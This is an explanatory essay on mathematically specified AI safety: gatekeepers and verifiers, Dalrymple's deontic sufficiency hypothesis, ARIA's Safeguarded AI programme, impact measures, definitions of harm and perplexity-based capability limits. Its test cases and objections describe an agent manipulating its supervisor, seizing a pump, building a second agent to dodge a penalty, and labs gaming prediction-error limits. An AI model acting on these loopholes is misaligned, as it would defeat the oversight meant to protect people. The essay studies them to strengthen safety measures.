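- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
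- **Verifier:** a program that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

At the water plant, a powerful AI might propose a dosing schedule and a proof that the schedule is safe. A small, trusted program, often called a gatekeeper, would check the proof and let the pump run only if the check succeeded.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

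(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1 in 10,000 and one step a minute, the figure for a whole day is 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 87%. But the engineers have to know ε, and it is hard to estimate the chance that they forgot a variable such as fluoride.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column are ours.

| Level | Type of specification | Example at the water plant |
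|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent runs unchecked |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system | Operators rate the agent's decisions |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | "Don't harm residents" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Chlorine never exceeds 4 mg/L |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | "No resident falls ill", where a network decides who is ill |
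| 5 | Formal parts written by AI, all audited by people | Hundreds of rules about the plant, each checked by an engineer |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Every way the plant could hurt anyone |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The town's whole idea of a good life |

The properties audited so far, including RSS and the Wi-Fi rules, are roughly at level 3. A rule against human extinction would probably need to be at a higher level, because it would have to cover many kinds of events.

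Higher levels bring new problems, such as the level 4 proof's assumption that the network recognizes illness correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm can match people's judgments in normal situations but stop matching them once an AI optimizes for it. They also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has less reason to keep optimizing. Once the chlorine is below 4 mg/L, the agent gains nothing by lowering it further, whereas "make residents as healthy as possible" always leaves more to do.

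### Would a short list of rules be enough?

Level 7 may not be necessary. In 2022 Dalrymple proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what rules require or forbid). As *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes it, the hypothesis begins with "a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories". Each feature gives a finite stretch of history a score, which is zero if nothing bad happened and negative if something did. The hypothesis is that it is feasible to keep all the scores near zero, and that if they stay there, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe.

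*Safety First* explains that avoiding terrible outcomes may be separable from getting everything people want. If it is, nobody has to solve ethics before making AI safe.

Dalrymple's leading candidate is a set of rules that would forbid the AI from crossing certain boundaries without permission. The boundaries would be defined using Markov blankets, a statistical way to separate a thing from its surroundings. A person's blanket consists of the variables through which the outside world and the person's insides affect each other. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple expected rules like this to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

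This is a claim about coverage. If P₁ to Pₖ are the rules and L is the set of histories that end in an existential catastrophe, its strictest form is

M∩A∩P₁∩…∩Pₖ∩L = ∅.

Dalrymple's version is weaker, since it requires only that a catastrophe be very unlikely.

One history in this set would refute the strict claim for a particular list of rules. Suppose companies and governments gradually hand their decisions to AI because it is cheaper and usually right. Nobody is attacked or forced, so no boundary is crossed. After fifty years, people can no longer run anything themselves or take back control. A simple boundary rule permits this history, even though it ends in permanent disempowerment, one of the three endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki define.

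This does not refute the hypothesis, which says only that some suitable list exists. Dalrymple could add the rule "people can always take back control", and someone could then look for a catastrophe that the longer list permits. The hypothesis would become doubtful if the list kept growing until nobody could understand it, or if every list that excluded the catastrophes also ruled out most useful actions. To refute it, a critic would have to show that every manageable list fails, which is much harder than finding a gap in one.

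*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses doubt that any finite set of rules could ensure safety. One short rule, such as "chlorine never exceeds 4 mg/L", can exclude infinitely many histories, so finiteness alone isn't the problem. The difficulty is finding equally broad rules for catastrophes that have little in common.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme now funds

Dalrymple led a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that tried to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

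The programme has since cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this training to the programme's software tools.

Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis the programme published in May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end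 in late 2027.

These projects could prevent a lot of harm, but they are unlikely to settle whether a short list of rules would prevent extinction. The programme's tools may be more relevant to coverage, since they help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions in specifications. The programme funds them because Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs.

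Ammann describes a type of specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI did nothing. Years of research on similar comparisons show that the result depends heavily on how "doing nothing" is defined.

### Measuring side effects

An impact measure is a score for how much an AI changes the world, used instead of a list of harms. Researchers hope that an AI with a low score will avoid damage that nobody thought to forbid.

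Victoria Krakovna and co-authors proposed relative reachability in 2018. It measures how many possible states of the world the agent has made harder to reach. Let c be the current state and b the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(x, s) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily state s can be reached from x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all n states:

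(1/n) Σₛ max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s)).

Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room and a vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states. From the baseline, with the vase whole, the robot can reach all four. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

Alexander Turner and co-authors proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. They give the agent a set of extra goals and measure how much an action changes its ability to achieve them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step, the penalty is

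Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The vertical bars mean gains count as well as losses. If the agent at the water plant gained control of the fluoride pump, it could pursue many goals more effectively. The penalty would therefore apply before the agent had done any damage, whereas relative reachability would count only the options the agent removed.

In both methods, the agent maximizes its reward minus a multiple of the penalty. This is a trade-off rather than a safety property, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. An engineer could turn it into a safety property by setting a limit that the total penalty must never exceed.

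### Fourteen test cases

AI safety researchers have collected 14 test cases for such measures, many of them from earlier papers. The table shows how the measures published at the time and some simpler rules performed on these cases.

| Situation | What the agent should do | Which measures pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in a robot's path | Walk around it | Almost all pass |
| The robot has already broken one of two vases | Spare the other | All known measures pass, but a fixed charge for having done any damage would fail |
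| Baking bread requires grinding wheat, which can't be undone | Grind it | All known measures pass if the penalty's weight isn't too high |
| The robot's owner is eating sushi while it folds laundry | Let the owner eat | Measures that count only the robot's own effects pass, but a list of permitted changes to the world can fail |
| The robot has taken a vase off a conveyor belt to save it | Leave it off | Published measures pass, but penalising every departure from what would have happened without the robot fails |
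| A box blocks the way, and pushing it down would leave it stuck | Push it sideways | Almost all pass |
| A new nuclear plant will leak radiation unless the agent adds safety features | Add them | Measures that penalise any difference from doing nothing from now on can fail |
| Cooling a data centre disturbs air molecules as much as starting an ice age would | Cool it normally | Measures pass only if they look at averages, or other features people care about, instead of individual molecules |
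| Cooling a data centre shifts hurricanes, and the agent could aim them at industrial countries | Cool it normally | Counting hurricanes fails, because their total number stays the same |
| Painting a car pink will lead its owner to post about it | Let the owner notice | Trying to keep the world as it was fails, because it favours tricking the owner |
| The agent foresees that its supervisor will order an ice age tomorrow, and could manipulate them tonight | Usually, not manipulate them | All published measures were thought to fail, but this was later disputed |
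| The agent could make a sandwich or persuade people to release destructive machines | Make the sandwich | All known measures pass |
| Serving biscuits instead of apricots would swing an election | Disputed | Most measures choose apricots |
| A superb breakfast that only the agent can cook would swing an election | Probably cook a normal breakfast | Most measures choose the normal breakfast |

The results look good for the simple cases, but four of the cases adapt examples from the paper that introduced relative reachability. A measure's success on examples its designers had in mind is weak evidence that it works on cases they had not considered.

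The two measures defined above can treat the nuclear plant's safety features differently. By our analysis, relative reachability does not penalise the features, because keeping the land usable removes few options. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, so it can penalise the features if even one step of delay would let radiation out.

How disruptive the data centre's cooling looks depends on the choice of variables. If the measure tracks every air molecule, normal cooling looks as disruptive as an ice age, but if it tracks average temperatures, the ice age looks much more disruptive. Choosing the variables therefore involves part of the judgment about which changes matter.

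The supervisor case prompted a debate about what "doing nothing" means. One researcher suggested that measures would pass if they updated the baseline at every step. Someone replied that an inactive agent would ignore tomorrow's order, so carrying it out would still have a high impact compared with the baseline. They later withdrew this reply because such measures often compare two futures in which the agent becomes inactive after tonight's action. Manipulation would then not reduce tonight's penalty. But an agent that plans ahead might still try to avoid tomorrow's penalty, so this does not seem to settle the matter.

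People disagree about whether the agent should serve the biscuits, and a formula can't settle that disagreement. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author argued that the agent should serve them, because all sorts of minor events could swing such a close election. Others worry about an agent that could influence many close decisions in this way.

The list also has gaps. Armstrong later described one, in which an agent builds a second agent to do its work. The first agent's own abilities barely change, so attainable utility preservation may assign only a small penalty even if the second becomes powerful.

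Both measures also miss harm caused by inaction at the water plant. Suppose the chlorine pump runs only while the agent sends it commands. If the agent does nothing, its penalty is zero under both measures, but the pump stops, pathogens pass through the plant and residents fall ill. The verdict is still "permitted", however low the engineers set the limit.

### Harm compared with what?

The causal definitions of harm also depend on a comparison. In 2022 Jonathan Richens and co-authors defined counterfactual harm by asking how much better off somebody would have been under a default action. If a person ends up with utility u, and would have had utility u′ under the default, the harm is

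max(0, u′ − u),

averaged over the possible values of u′ given what actually happened.

This separates harm from benefit, which a simple total can't do. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 residents would fall ill if the plant left the water untreated.

| Treatment | Illnesses prevented | Illnesses caused | Total ill | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but clean | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong with a toxic by-product | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

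Both treatments leave 20 people ill. The second harms 20 people who would have been healthy with untreated water, so a rule against counterfactual harm would forbid it and allow the first. But if the default were a perfect treatment, both would harm 20 people. And if the default is untreated water, an agent that never treats the water does no harm.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern objected to relying on such a simple comparison. In their definition, also from 2022, an action harms someone when the outcome is worse than a default level of utility and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one.

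The difference matters when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose the agent stops treating the water an hour before a saboteur would have done the same. Residents would have fallen ill anyway, so a simple comparison shows no harm. Beckers and co-authors use a more careful definition of causation that can hold fixed the fact that the saboteur never acted. If the agent had kept treating the water and the saboteur had still done nothing, the residents would have stayed healthy, so the agent caused the illness.

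If the engineers set the default utility at good health, the definition by Beckers and co-authors also covers the agent that never treats the water. This makes it a better basis for a safety property at the plant. But someone still has to choose the default, and that choice is harder for effects on jobs or elections than for illness.

### A limit on text prediction

A limit on an AI's capabilities doesn't require a definition of harm, because an AI too weak to cause any catastrophe is also too weak to cause one that nobody listed.

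Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use a measure of text prediction to compare AI models and inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to AI's intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

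The measure is perplexity. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text during pretraining, the first stage of its training. If it gives probability pᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next, its average prediction error over N fragments is

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e raised to this number. AI researchers call the error "loss", but we will say "prediction error" to avoid confusion with losses such as deaths.

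The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures the error on private computer code kept out of the training data. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the error is calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

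A possible rule is "no lab trains a model with a prediction error below 0.7 until it can monitor AI behaviour well enough". We made up the number. Once the labs define "well enough", the rule is a safety property, and it is much easier to check than a rule against extinction.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic that prediction error misses much of what makes models capable because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, but a limit on prediction error would treat them alike because their errors are almost the same, about 0.904.

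Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game and expects that a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each lab measures the error on its own code, so the same number can mean different things at different labs.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models, capabilities at a fixed perplexity improved about 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov considers it far from certain that the same would hold.

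Suppose a lab keeps its model's prediction error just above the limit, uses reinforcement learning to make the model an expert hacker, and somebody uses it to shut down a country's water plants. An auditor applying the limit would classify this scenario as "permitted". The limit could still be useful as one rule among several, and Kaplan notes that Pachocki also wanted limits based on other measurements. To rely on prediction error alone, an auditor would have to assume that no model above the limit can cause a catastrophe, however the lab trains it afterwards. Kaplan's and Ivanov's figures both suggest that this assumption would become less reliable over time.

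### Is a complete definition impossible?

In 2025 Robin Young argued that no specification can ever capture harm completely. The argument uses information theory. Let O record whether a history is truly harmful, and C whether the specification classifies it as harmful. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits. The mutual information I(O;C) is how much of this uncertainty C removes. Young claims that when harm is defined outside the specification, some uncertainty always remains:

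H(O) > I(O;C).

This does not follow from the definitions. By a standard identity,

H(O) − I(O;C) = H(O | C),

which is the uncertainty about harm that remains once we know the specification's answer. It is zero whenever the specification's answer settles whether a history is harmful. Suppose a health authority defines harmful water as water with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine, and the engineers copy the definition. Harm is defined outside their specification, but the two always agree, so nothing is left over.

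Young gets the strict inequality only by assuming that the specification doesn't settle every case, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The assumption is plausible for harm in general, because people disagree about borderline cases and nobody has written a rule that handles them all, but information theory doesn't support it.

Even if Young's conclusion is true, it does not rule out narrow, cautious constraints, which may forbid harmless things as long as they forbid every catastrophe. Young also proposes a score, I(O;C)/H(O), for how much of harm a specification captures.

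| Specification | Harmful histories forbidden | Harmless histories forbidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 31% |
| Precise | 9 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 83% |

We calculate that the precise specification scores much higher than the cautious one, even though it permits a harmful history and the cautious one permits none. If the permitted harm is human extinction, most people would choose the cautious specification.

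The deontic sufficiency hypothesis requires only this kind of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise describe rules that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Young's inequality does not show whether such rules would leave an AI able to do useful work.

### Do the proofs apply to the physical world?

A more practical objection from critics of Guaranteed Safe AI is that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that matter most involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely. They cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check its landing software for internal errors, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. By one estimate, about 80% of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from sources other than software.

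Biology is harder still. The critics argue that to predict what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate an entire human body, with around 36 trillion cells, for years, starting from detailed measurements of that body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Supporters reply that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be precise. The engineers at the water plant don't need to know the exact chlorine concentration if they can show that it stays below 4 mg/L. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would include a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would check that the system is safe for each.

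The supporters also propose safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if they differ. The advanced AI may act only while the backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. This works if the backup can restore safety, which it can't do once a virus has escaped.

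The supporters suggest checking whether any of a virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell. If none would, they argue, the virus can't infect people. This check is far easier than simulating a body, but requiring viruses to pass it would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

The reply weakens the claim that only a complete simulation would be enough, but the proposed rule would still permit a famine, because a virus could destroy the world's wheat without entering a human cell. Other supporters would allow machines to make only the DNA sequences that a biosafety board has approved. This would stop the wheat virus too, unless the board approved it by mistake, but scientists would have to wait for approval before trying anything new.

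Another objection is that supporters justify Guaranteed Safe AI by the dangers of very general AI, but defend its feasibility with examples from narrow, well-understood fields. Supporters partly concede this. They recommend the approach for tasks such as running power grids and securing software, and do not expect it to make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended. Secure power grids would limit the damage a hostile AI could do. But the AI that persuades people to release destructive machines needs only language, and that harm can't be expressed in a gatekeeper's model if the model has no variables for what people believe.
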